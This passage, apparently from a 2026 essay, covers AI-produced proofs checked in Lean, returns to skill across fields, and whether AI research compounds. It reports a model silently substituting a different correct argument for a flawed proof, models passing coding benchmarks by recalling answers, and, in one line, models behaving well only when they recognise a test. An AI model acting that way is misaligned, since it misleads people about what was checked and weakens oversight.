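The Riemann Hypothesis was a favorable case. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of it for Mathlib more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities explained how they checked the rest in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces:

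1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library without errors. They all obtained the same export, a file containing the finished proof in the kernel's own language.
3. Volunteers wrote a new file that imports only Mathlib and isolates the statement. Two independent tools compared this with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found that they were identical.
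4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the export. The export is inert, meaning that it contains no code to run, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have interfered.

A flaw in Lean's logic could still make all the checkers accept a false theorem. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, therefore come with a formal proof that they can't do this. The proof assumes set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics.

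Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the checker con-leche accepted the proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds, and another, nanoda, in just under 28 minutes. A third checker went through the 175,187 files one at a time. Five files reached a limit on the number of steps, but passed when he raised it. Sutherland confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether it could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Those derivations would probably have failed if Mathlib had defined the zeta function wrongly, so they test the formal statement as well as the proof.

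According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's log for November 22 still listed a recheck of the full export with Lean's official kernel as unfinished, although the joint statement had already included that kernel among the successful checkers. This discrepancy is a poor reason to doubt the theorem, since so many other checkers accepted the proof.

The generalized part of the result covers all Dirichlet L-functions, a family of close relatives of the zeta function, but not every function to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Institute will consider awarding its prize only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

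### The Navier–Stokes code and paper

Alpöge published no ordinary paper, so there was nothing to compare his code with. OpenAI published both a paper and Lean code for its Navier–Stokes result. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his co-authors compared the two and found that they do not contain the same proof.

A checked proof can easily differ from the human-readable proof it was based on. An AI system starts with a formal theorem and a human-readable proof, and revises its Lean code until the code compiles. Any valid proof of the theorem counts as success. If the original proof contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by using a different argument.

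Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code compiled. The theorem was true, but a reader who took the compiled code as a check of the original proof would have been misled.

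They then compared OpenAI's paper with its code. One lemma concerns a periodic function F on a two-dimensional space and an operation that undoes a derivative in a fixed direction. In the paper, controlling m derivatives of the result requires m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5.

The difference comes from an infinite sum. Both proofs break F into waves, each labeled by a pair of whole numbers k. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4). Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives by up to |k|^m, which leaves terms of size 1/|k|³. The number of pairs at a distance of about r from the origin grows in proportion to r, so the sum behaves like the sum of r/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof starts with one more derivative and gets 1/|k|⁴, whose sum is also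 finite. The Lean theorem is weaker, but that gives no reason to think the paper's lemma is false.

The other discrepancy is larger. The paper proves a bound on the effect of pressure as a step towards showing that two solutions must be the same. The Lean version of the bound depends on an extra quantity and has a substantially different proof, and the paper's bound can't be derived from it. Astra pointed out each discrepancy in a little over three minutes, but the authors took much longer to check them by hand.

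Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether the paper is correct. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore as secure as the Lean check made it, but the paper needs the same refereeing as any other. The refereeing matters because anyone who wants to use the method elsewhere will learn it from the paper.

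### Withdrawn and withheld proofs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in October because of one wrong sign. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim. Because mathematical results build on one another, mistakes accumulate when people use a result before anyone has checked it properly.

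Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This would have helped readers decide which theorems to believe. The sign error might still have remained in the manuscript, though, because an AI translating the proof into Lean could have fixed it only in the code.

More errors are likely in the mathematical work OpenAI published. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

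OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory is less well supported than any of these, because its committee of physicists hasn't released the proof. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in October complained that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress.

Lean can't establish that a proof is original, either. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's August release used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

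### The Clay Institute's wording

Two texts in ordinary language can also fail to match. OpenAI says it proved versions C and D of the official Navier–Stokes problem, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, but that it won't claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats this as a sign that the company doubts its result meets the criteria.

OpenAI could have other reasons. It was in a dispute over credit, and the prize is less than the several million dollars that the proof cost. The wording isn't much of an obstacle, since versions C and D explicitly allow the force.

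If experts who care only about the version without a force are disappointed, it is because the official problem was broader than their question. Comparing the Lean code with the official text would not have revealed that. The institute still has to decide whether to accept the result.

### Whether theorems are the right measure

Even if every published theorem were true and faithfully stated, some mathematicians would still object to counting theorems. Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, gives an example in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*. An AI could prove that squaring any multiple of 2 gives a multiple of 4, then that squaring any multiple of 3 gives a multiple of 9, and so on without end, but all these theorems would contain the same idea.

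William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work on geometry, argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics" (quoted in The New Indian Express). He wrote that they aren't trying to meet a quota of theorems.

Thurston was partly describing his own experience. Early in his career he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then began leaving the subject, and some advised students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed plenty of interesting questions remained. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into giving others the background and ideas they needed to join in.

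Tao made a similar complaint about the Riemann proof. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," he said, comparing it to strip-mining, which yields all the fruits at once and leaves the landscape barren. He said this within weeks of the publication of 17 million lines of code, so his remark is better evidence of what mathematicians had learned by then than of what the proof contains.

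Sanderson's objection goes further, because it applies even to mathematics that people understand. In his interview with Patel, he describes Fermat's Last Theorem as a connection between two "mountains" of ideas, one about elliptic curves and one about modular forms. Mathematicians had to develop both before anyone could ask whether they were connected. A proof checker can confirm the connection within minutes, but according to Sanderson, it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was worth having, as it did for some of Galois's ideas.

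If he is right, the most valuable part of mathematics is among the slowest work in any field to check. A model can't learn to invent good concepts from a reward that arrives in a hundred years, and a mathematician's career is too short to learn from it either.

### The value of knowing that something is true

People can apply some results without knowing why they are true, though David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, argues otherwise in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026). In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers that is always correct if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. A later version can check a 300-digit number with fewer than a million simple calculations. A programmer can now rely on this test without understanding any of Alpöge's proof.

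The practical gain from this example is small, because in 2002 mathematicians found a fast primality test that doesn't depend on the hypothesis, and most software uses quicker tests with a tiny chance of error. But many other theorems begin with "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true", and all of those now hold without that condition. Knowing the truth also saves people from trying to prove something false, as they did for decades with the unit distance conjecture.

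When mathematicians already know a theorem is true, a formal proof adds much less. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Claude agents took 11 days to write a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to lead a project to formalize the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

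### Explaining machine proofs

People can also learn from a proof that a machine found. After the unit distance result, human mathematicians wrote a companion paper explaining it, and Sawin obtained an explicit exponent. OpenAI says the result has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science.

The Lean version of the counterexample was also useful. In a post reproduced by skybrian-links.exe.xyz (2026), Buzzard recalls that in 2025 formalizing global class field theory, a major part of number theory, seemed like a fantasy. In June 2026 Alexeev announced that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete formal proof of the counterexample. Buzzard soon realized that the code, which he describes as "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent", contained useful mathematics.

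A formal proof can even help people work through an argument they don't yet understand. Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and Johan Commelin led the team that formalized it in Lean. According to Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

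Formalization projects often use a "blueprint", which the Simons Foundation describes as a map of every formal statement in a proof and how the statements depend on one another. A reader can use it to find the few steps on which everything else relies. A blueprint may not be enough for the largest machine proofs. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, and readers would need a guide to a map that large.

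Lean makes it safe to shorten a proof, because anyone can remove or replace a part and check whether the rest still works. An AI could practice shortening proofs as readily as proving theorems. Explaining a proof is harder to practice, since a shorter proof can be more obscure and only a reader can say whether an explanation helped. The work of explaining the Riemann proof has barely begun. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has published a draft explaining its methods, and Alpöge says he wants to understand the whole argument and make it readable. He estimates that his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages (Mint, 2026).

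### Proving theorems and building theories

There is good evidence that skill has steep returns in proving theorems, mainly because AlphaProof improved so much with training while the kernel stayed the same. The larger results of 2026 point in the same direction but are harder to compare.

There is no comparable evidence for theory building. Returns to skill might be even steeper there, because a concept like Galois's can help everyone who later works on the subject. But historians know which concepts succeeded, and it is easy to forget the equally able people whose ideas led nowhere. No AI system has yet produced a theory that mathematicians have widely adopted, and it is too early to expect one.

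To learn something without waiting a century, researchers could ask several generations of models to write a short library of definitions and lemmas for the same subject, but not show them which theorems it would later help to prove. The same prover could then attempt those theorems with each library, using the same computing budget each time. If it proves far more of them with the stronger models' libraries, returns to skill are steep for at least one part of building theories. A similar experiment could give mathematicians different models' explanations of a proof, then test how well the mathematicians solve related problems. Both experiments would miss the value of a concept whose main use is in a subject that nobody has started yet.

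## Which practical problems share the structure of mathematics

Mathematics has an agreed standard of success, little noise, no opponent, and results that are easy to check and that build on each other. Practical problems have different combinations of these features, so comparing them helps to show which features make the rewards for skill so steep.

In this table, "yes" means a field resembles mathematics in that respect. The entries are rough judgments, and some would change for a different problem in the same field.

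| Field | Agreed standard | Easy checking | Little noise | No opponent | Results accumulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Poker | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Algorithm optimization | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Software with tests | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Formally verified software | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
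| Chip verification | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Protein structure prediction | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Drug development | Mostly | No | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Dietary advice | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |

### Games

Chess and Go have exact rules and involve no chance, and a program can score a game as soon as it ends. A single move is harder to judge because its value depends on everything that could follow. Players record good openings, but their opponents can study the same records, so results accumulate only partly.

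Both games reward skill steeply even though there is an opponent. The opponent can help in training, because a program that plays against a copy of itself always faces an opponent of its own strength and so gets the mixture of wins and losses it needs to learn from. AlphaProof had no such opponent, so Google DeepMind had to supply its practice problems.

Skill in games has a limit, whereas a mathematician can always try a harder theorem. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that draughts is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A player who never makes a mistake has nothing to gain from more skill.

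Poker also involves luck, so although the rules determine who won each hand, it takes a very long time to find out who plays better. Suppose a good player of no-limit Texas hold'em wins an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet), with a realistic standard deviation of 100 big blinds over 100 hands. Her chance of being ahead is 52% after 100 hands, 69% after 10,000 and 98% after 160,000.

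AI systems still surpassed the best players. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) describes Pluribus, which worked out its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself for eight days on a single server. It then beat professionals at six-player tables by about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. The match lasted only 10,000 hands, so Brown and Sandholm used the known odds of every card to subtract much of the luck. Even after this correction, the margin was slightly under two standard errors. Their earlier program, Libratus, had beaten four professionals more convincingly at two-player poker, over 120,000 hands.

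In the passage that Noahpinion quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as one of relatively few tasks in which AI can go far beyond people. Poker is another, although chance decides many of its hands, so noise alone doesn't make returns to skill flat. This doesn't refute their argument about irreducible error, because poker professionals evidently weren't near the limit that such error sets.

Chess, Go and poker each have an exact standard of success, and players can make a nearly endless number of quick attempts that a program can score correctly. These features seem to matter more than whether a game involves an opponent or luck. A poker player can average out the luck by playing enough hands. A company that launches a product every two years can't do that, and its competitors can also change what it takes to succeed by inventing a different product.

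### AlphaEvolve

Algorithm optimization means finding a program that does the same job as an existing one using less time, memory or electricity. Engineers can agree on a number to improve and measure it by running the program. Running times vary a little, but repeating the measurement is easy. Nobody is trying to make the program slower, and once someone finds a better program, everyone can keep using it.

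Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve for problems like this. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, calls it a clever form of guess-and-check. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. An engineer writes a simple working program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies an evaluator, which is a function that scores any version of the program.
2. AlphaEvolve selects an earlier version from its database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
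3. A language model proposes edits. In the 2025 system, a fast model supplied many ideas and a stronger one supplied occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program. It can start with easy tests, so that bad versions fail before they use much computing time.
5. The new version goes into the database, which keeps a variety of approaches as well as the highest scorers, and the loop starts again.

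One of its first practical successes was in Google's data centers. A program called Borg assigns jobs to machines, and it can waste capacity if a job uses up a machine's processors while most of the memory is idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more otherwise, so the formula favors machines where the job would take similar shares of both.

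Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 2.5 processors and 40 gigabytes free, so c is 0.8, m is 0.1, and the score is about −9. Borg would choose A. On B, the job would leave 36 gigabytes of memory free with only half a processor to use it.

The evaluator for this problem was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the formula on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen, and Google adopted it throughout its data centers. Measurements there, which are stronger evidence than a simulator score, confirmed the simulator's results. The formula recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. A mistake would also have done limited damage, because the formula only ranks machines that Borg has already identified as able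 to run the job.

AlphaEvolve also improved computing kernels, which are small programs that a larger program runs repeatedly and are unrelated to Lean's kernel. One kernel multiplies large grids of numbers during the training of Google's Gemini models. It has to divide each grid into tiles, and the best tile size depends on many details of the chip. AlphaEvolve tried different rules for choosing the tile size and measured the running time on real chips. The search used half of the grid shapes, and the final test used the other half. The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

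These two percentages imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that.

Novikov and colleagues also tested whether the language model's ability matters when an evaluator catches its mistakes. AlphaEvolve did worse at finding methods for multiplying grids of numbers when it used only a small model, even though the evaluator was the same. This is good evidence that skill still improves the results of this kind of search, though it comes from one family of problems and three runs per setting.

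Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists results from the following year. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes by 20%. It also raised the share of electricity grid problems for which a neural network found a workable plan from 14% to over 88%. The delivery company FM Logistic reported 10.4% more efficient routes. All these figures come from Google and its customers, who had little reason to publicize failed attempts.

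Writing the evaluator can be hard. Although Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that most of the mathematical experiments took hours to set up, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An engineer who forgets to limit memory use, for example, may get a very fast program that needs more memory than the machine has. AlphaEvolve also can't help with a problem if someone has to carry out each experiment by hand.

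### Verified software and chips

An evaluator like this tests a program on only some inputs, so it can miss errors. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues give the tiny example of a program that divides x by y if x is smaller, and y by x otherwise. Testing it with x = 4 and y = 2, then with x = 8 and y = 16, runs every line without trouble. But if x is 0 and y is −1, the program divides by zero. A human tester would find this error quickly, but can't be sure of finding every such case in a program of 10,000 lines.

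Klein and colleagues instead proved that a real program, seL4, behaves correctly on all inputs. seL4 is a microkernel, the small part of an operating system that has full control over the machine. A mistake there can damage everything else, so getting it right is worth a lot of effort.

The seL4 microkernel has three descriptions. The first is an abstract specification of what it should do, the second specifies how it should do it, and the third is the C code itself. For example, the first lets the microkernel run any program that is ready. The second requires it to choose programs by priority and have them take turns, and the C code does this with linked lists. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked a proof that the second description follows the first and that the C code follows the second.

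If the proof's assumptions are true, seL4 never crashes or freezes in the middle of a request, and it never writes past the end of a block of memory, an error attackers often exploit to take over a computer. This holds even if the programs running on it are faulty or malicious.

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, with 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 on the proof itself. Designing and programming seL4 had taken about two and a half person-years. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, each line of code required 23 lines of proof and half a working day to prove.

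The team found 160 bugs while comparing the C code with the second specification. Testing, early use and automatic analysis had found only 16 of these. But when one new feature changed less than 5% of the code, verifying the code again took about a person-year because the feature broke facts that much of the proof relied on. So results accumulate in verified software, but less reliably than in mathematics, where adding a new theorem doesn't require proving Pythagoras's theorem again.

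seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people still have to trust:

- about 340 lines of low-level code on one common type of chip, and about 1,200 lines that start the system
- the hardware, including any device that can write directly to memory
- for the proof that secrets don't leak, the absence of leaks outside the model, such as a program inferring a secret from how long something takes

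The original proof also assumed that the compiler correctly translated C into the instructions a chip runs. The seL4 project later removed that assumption for some types of chip by checking the translated program.

Users can go wrong in other ways. Andronick points out in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that the proofs don't cover every configuration of seL4, so someone who downloads it may not have a verified one. They may also set up the rest of the system badly, or count on a property that nobody proved. This is why the table has "mostly" for the agreed standard. Similarly, an attacker can look for a device or a user that doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, though they can't make the theorem false.

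Finding proofs like these should reward skill about as steeply as mathematics does, because the checker is just as strict. Kleppmann predicts that AI will make formal verification mainstream, and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) already tests language models on seL4's theorems. If proofs became easier to produce, people would still have to decide what to prove.

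Chip designers have a clearer standard, since the manual defines what each instruction must do. They also have a strong reason to check a design before manufacturing, because chips are hard to repair afterwards. In 1994 a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. Intel estimated that the error would affect about one in nine billion random divisions, but still took a $475 million charge to replace chips. Engineers can't test every possible division, because two 64-bit numbers have about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, which would take roughly 10²² years to test at a billion a second. They can instead prove that an arithmetic circuit is correct, and reuse both the circuit and the proof. Complete processors are often too large for this, so engineers also rely on simulation.

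AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that Google's ordinary design software independently found the same improvement later in the design process. Even a perfect circuit design leaves out some physics. For example, repeatedly reading one row in some memory chips can change bits in the next row, and attackers have used this to break into computers.

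### Software with incomplete tests

Most software is tested but not proved correct. It still resembles mathematics in that programs usually give the same result each time, only some of them attract attackers, and programmers constantly reuse each other's code. The main difference is that tests often fail to capture what people want, and people may not agree on what they want.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real projects. A model reads a problem description and writes a fix, which has to pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws.

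In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that weren't in the description. One task only accepted solutions containing a function called get_annotation. In another 18.8%, the tests covered problems the description didn't mention. One description mentioned a single bug, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others.

The flawed tasks made up at least 16% of the full set, so if all of them were impossible, a perfect programmer could have scored at most 84%. The best score had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed. A flawed checker can therefore make returns to skill look flat near the top even if they aren't.

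Models could still pass some of these tasks by remembering the answers, because the tasks came from public projects. The models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes. The tests for one task required an option called edit_only, although the task's description didn't. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had added this option.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. It audited the set's 731 public tasks and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% were broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. Memory or a lucky guess may have helped, but some tests were also weak enough to accept incomplete fixes. Human reviewers considered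 weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and OpenAI's AI reviewers in 4.1%.

Weak tests matter less in a company if people also review the code. He et al. (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that wanted its programmers to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. But the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI automatically reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

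Code quality didn't obviously get much worse. He and colleagues estimated that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, pull requests per developer were up 1.8-fold, while those undoing an earlier change were up only 1.4-fold. This is only partly reassuring, because programmers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. Requests written with AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, though this may be because the tasks were harder.

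Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A programmer can check within minutes whether a new button works, but may need months to find out whether anyone wanted it.

### Proteins, drugs and diets

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so checking a prediction for a new protein is slow. But by 2020, after decades of work, researchers had collected well over 100,000 measured structures in a public database. This gave AI developers a large set of known answers, and every laboratory could add to it.

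A regular contest called CASP tests protein structure predictions fairly by using structures that laboratories haven't yet published. AlphaFold's big jump in accuracy came at the 2020 contest. Checking a prediction involves little noise, although some proteins are flexible and have no single shape. Protein structure prediction therefore supports the view that other fields can follow mathematics, but it did so only after decades of laboratory work had made predictions checkable.

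Knowing a protein's structure is only the start of developing a drug. Chemists look for a molecule that attaches to the protein and changes what it does, and then have to find out whether this helps patients. Regulators set the standard of success, though patients may disagree about how many side effects a benefit is worth. Clinical trials take years, and patients get better or worse for reasons unrelated to the drug. Most diseases don't adapt to treatment, but bacteria and tumors can evolve resistance. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials gets approved.

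The best-known count of trial results for AI-discovered drugs is *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024). In phase I trials, which mainly test safety, 21 of 24 drugs (88%) succeeded, against a historical average of roughly 40% to 65%. In phase II trials, which test whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same as usual.

These samples are small. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 74%, so AI could be making drugs much more effective or not helping at all. The phase I result is stronger, but companies may have chosen safer projects or well-understood proteins. Still, we would expect this pattern if AI mostly improves properties that chemists can measure early, such as whether a molecule dissolves or harms the liver.

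Individual drugs have done well since then. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease whose target and molecular design were chosen with help from AI. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 milliliters more on average, while those on a placebo had lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients in four groups. Later that year, Takeda reported success in large phase III trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug discovered with software from the company Schrödinger. The software relies heavily on simulating physics, so people disagree about whether the drug counts as AI-designed. Neither result shows that AI-designed drugs succeed more often than others.

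Dietary advice is even harder to check. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Suppose a more sensible diet lowers the five-year risk of a heart attack from 4% to 3%. A trial would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and they would have to keep to the diet for all five years. People also disagree about how to weigh a longer life against enjoying dinner. Nobody is working to make the advice false, and nutritional knowledge does accumulate, but later studies often contradict earlier ones.

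Claims about nutrition were once much easier to check. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tested six treatments on 12 sailors with scurvy, giving each treatment to two of them. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered so quickly that one was fit for duty within six days. The data were at least as noisy as they would be today, but the effect was enormous, so 12 people were enough to show it. Researchers have since found most effects that large, so nutrition probably rewards skill less steeply now than it did in 1747.

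### Novices in a laboratory

People can also get good advice and be unable to carry it out. In a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

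That is four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the difference means very little. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have detected it less than a third of the time. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

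The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. But it still gives reason not to infer practical results from a model's score on written questions. A model can explain how to keep cells alive, but a novice may still contaminate the dish and not find out for days.

### A checkable core inside a larger problem

Many of these problems are hard to check as a whole but have a part that is easy to check. It is much easier to check whether a molecule attaches to a protein than whether it cures anyone. A program may pass its tests and still be useless. Even in nutrition, a laboratory can precisely measure the vitamin C in an orange.

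AI can improve the checkable part enormously without improving the whole very much. Suppose that a share s of the time a project takes is checkable work, and that AI makes this work k times as fast. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a program. If programming is 36% of the work for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, releases become 1.3 times as frequent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found these same increases, so their results are consistent with programming being about a third of the work, though there are other possible explanations, such as people writing a lot of code they never meant to release. If programming took no time at all, releases would still be only about 1.6 times as frequent. So beyond a certain point, a better programmer hardly speeds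 up the project, however steep the returns to skill are in programming itself.

The same applies to drug development. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve made some of Schrödinger's molecular simulations about four times as fast, and a Schrödinger manager expects that companies will be able to screen molecules in days instead of months as a result. But saving three months on a ten-year project shortens it by only 2.5%. Choosing better molecules would help much more. If one drug in five succeeded in clinical trials instead of one in ten, companies would need half as many trials for each new medicine. AI would then have to predict which molecules will succeed in those trials, which is much harder to check than the speed of a simulation.

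Researchers often try to make more of a problem checkable by measuring a stand-in for the result they want. Doctors had noticed that people with more HDL, or "good", cholesterol had fewer heart attacks, and a blood test can measure HDL quickly. In a trial of about 15,000 people, Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by 72%, but 93 of the patients taking it died, compared with 59 in the other group. A more skilled chemist who could check only HDL might have designed a drug that raised it further.

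## Whether AI research is enough like mathematics for gains to compound

AI research produces better AI systems, which can then do more AI research. I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion depends on this loop. AlphaEvolve provided a small example when it shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Drug discovery lacks this loop, because finding one good drug doesn't make an AI system better at finding the next.

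The steep returns to skill in mathematics matter for an intelligence explosion mainly if AI research also rewards skill steeply. If it does, each better model makes the next improvement easier to find, and the gains can compound. Otherwise, AI systems might settle most of the open conjectures in mathematics and still speed up their own development only slightly.

### Research tasks with and without a cheap check

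AI research is partly like mathematics and partly like drug development. The times in this table are rough judgments.

| Work | How to check it | Time the check takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making training code faster | Run it, time it and compare the output | Minutes |
| Finding out why a training job crashes | Apply the fix and restart the job | Minutes to hours |
| Lowering a small model's loss with the same computing power | Train the model and measure its loss | Hours to days |
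| Showing that a method works at full scale | Train a large model | Weeks to months |
| Choosing a question to work on | See what comes of it | Often years |
| Making a model safe | No complete test exists | Unknown |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Raising p from 1/4 to 1/2 on every token lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.69. Loss ranks unsuccessful attempts from better to worse, so it meets the condition in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that Lean's kernel fails.

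But companies want better large models, and a small model's loss is only a proxy for that, as HDL cholesterol was for heart attack risk. Some methods that improve small models don't improve large ones.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a team of Claude agents that worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

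Safety is especially hard to check because developers need to know what a model will do in situations they haven't thought of. A model may also behave well in a test only because it has recognized the test.

### The bottleneck formula

Amdahl's law applies to research projects too. If work with a cheap check takes a share v of the time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

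1 / ((1 − v) + v/s)

If 60% of the work is checkable (v = 0.6) and that part becomes 50 times faster (s = 50), the work as a whole becomes only 2.4 times faster. Even infinitely fast checkable work would raise that only to 2.5. If 90% is checkable, the same 50-fold speedup makes the whole 8.5 times faster. Making more of the work checkable therefore helps much more than speeding up the checkable part further.

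Anthropic has already run into bottlenecks of this kind. Its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and its staff have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

The formula is too pessimistic if researchers can change how they work. When code is almost free, for example, they can run ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more general formula from economics:

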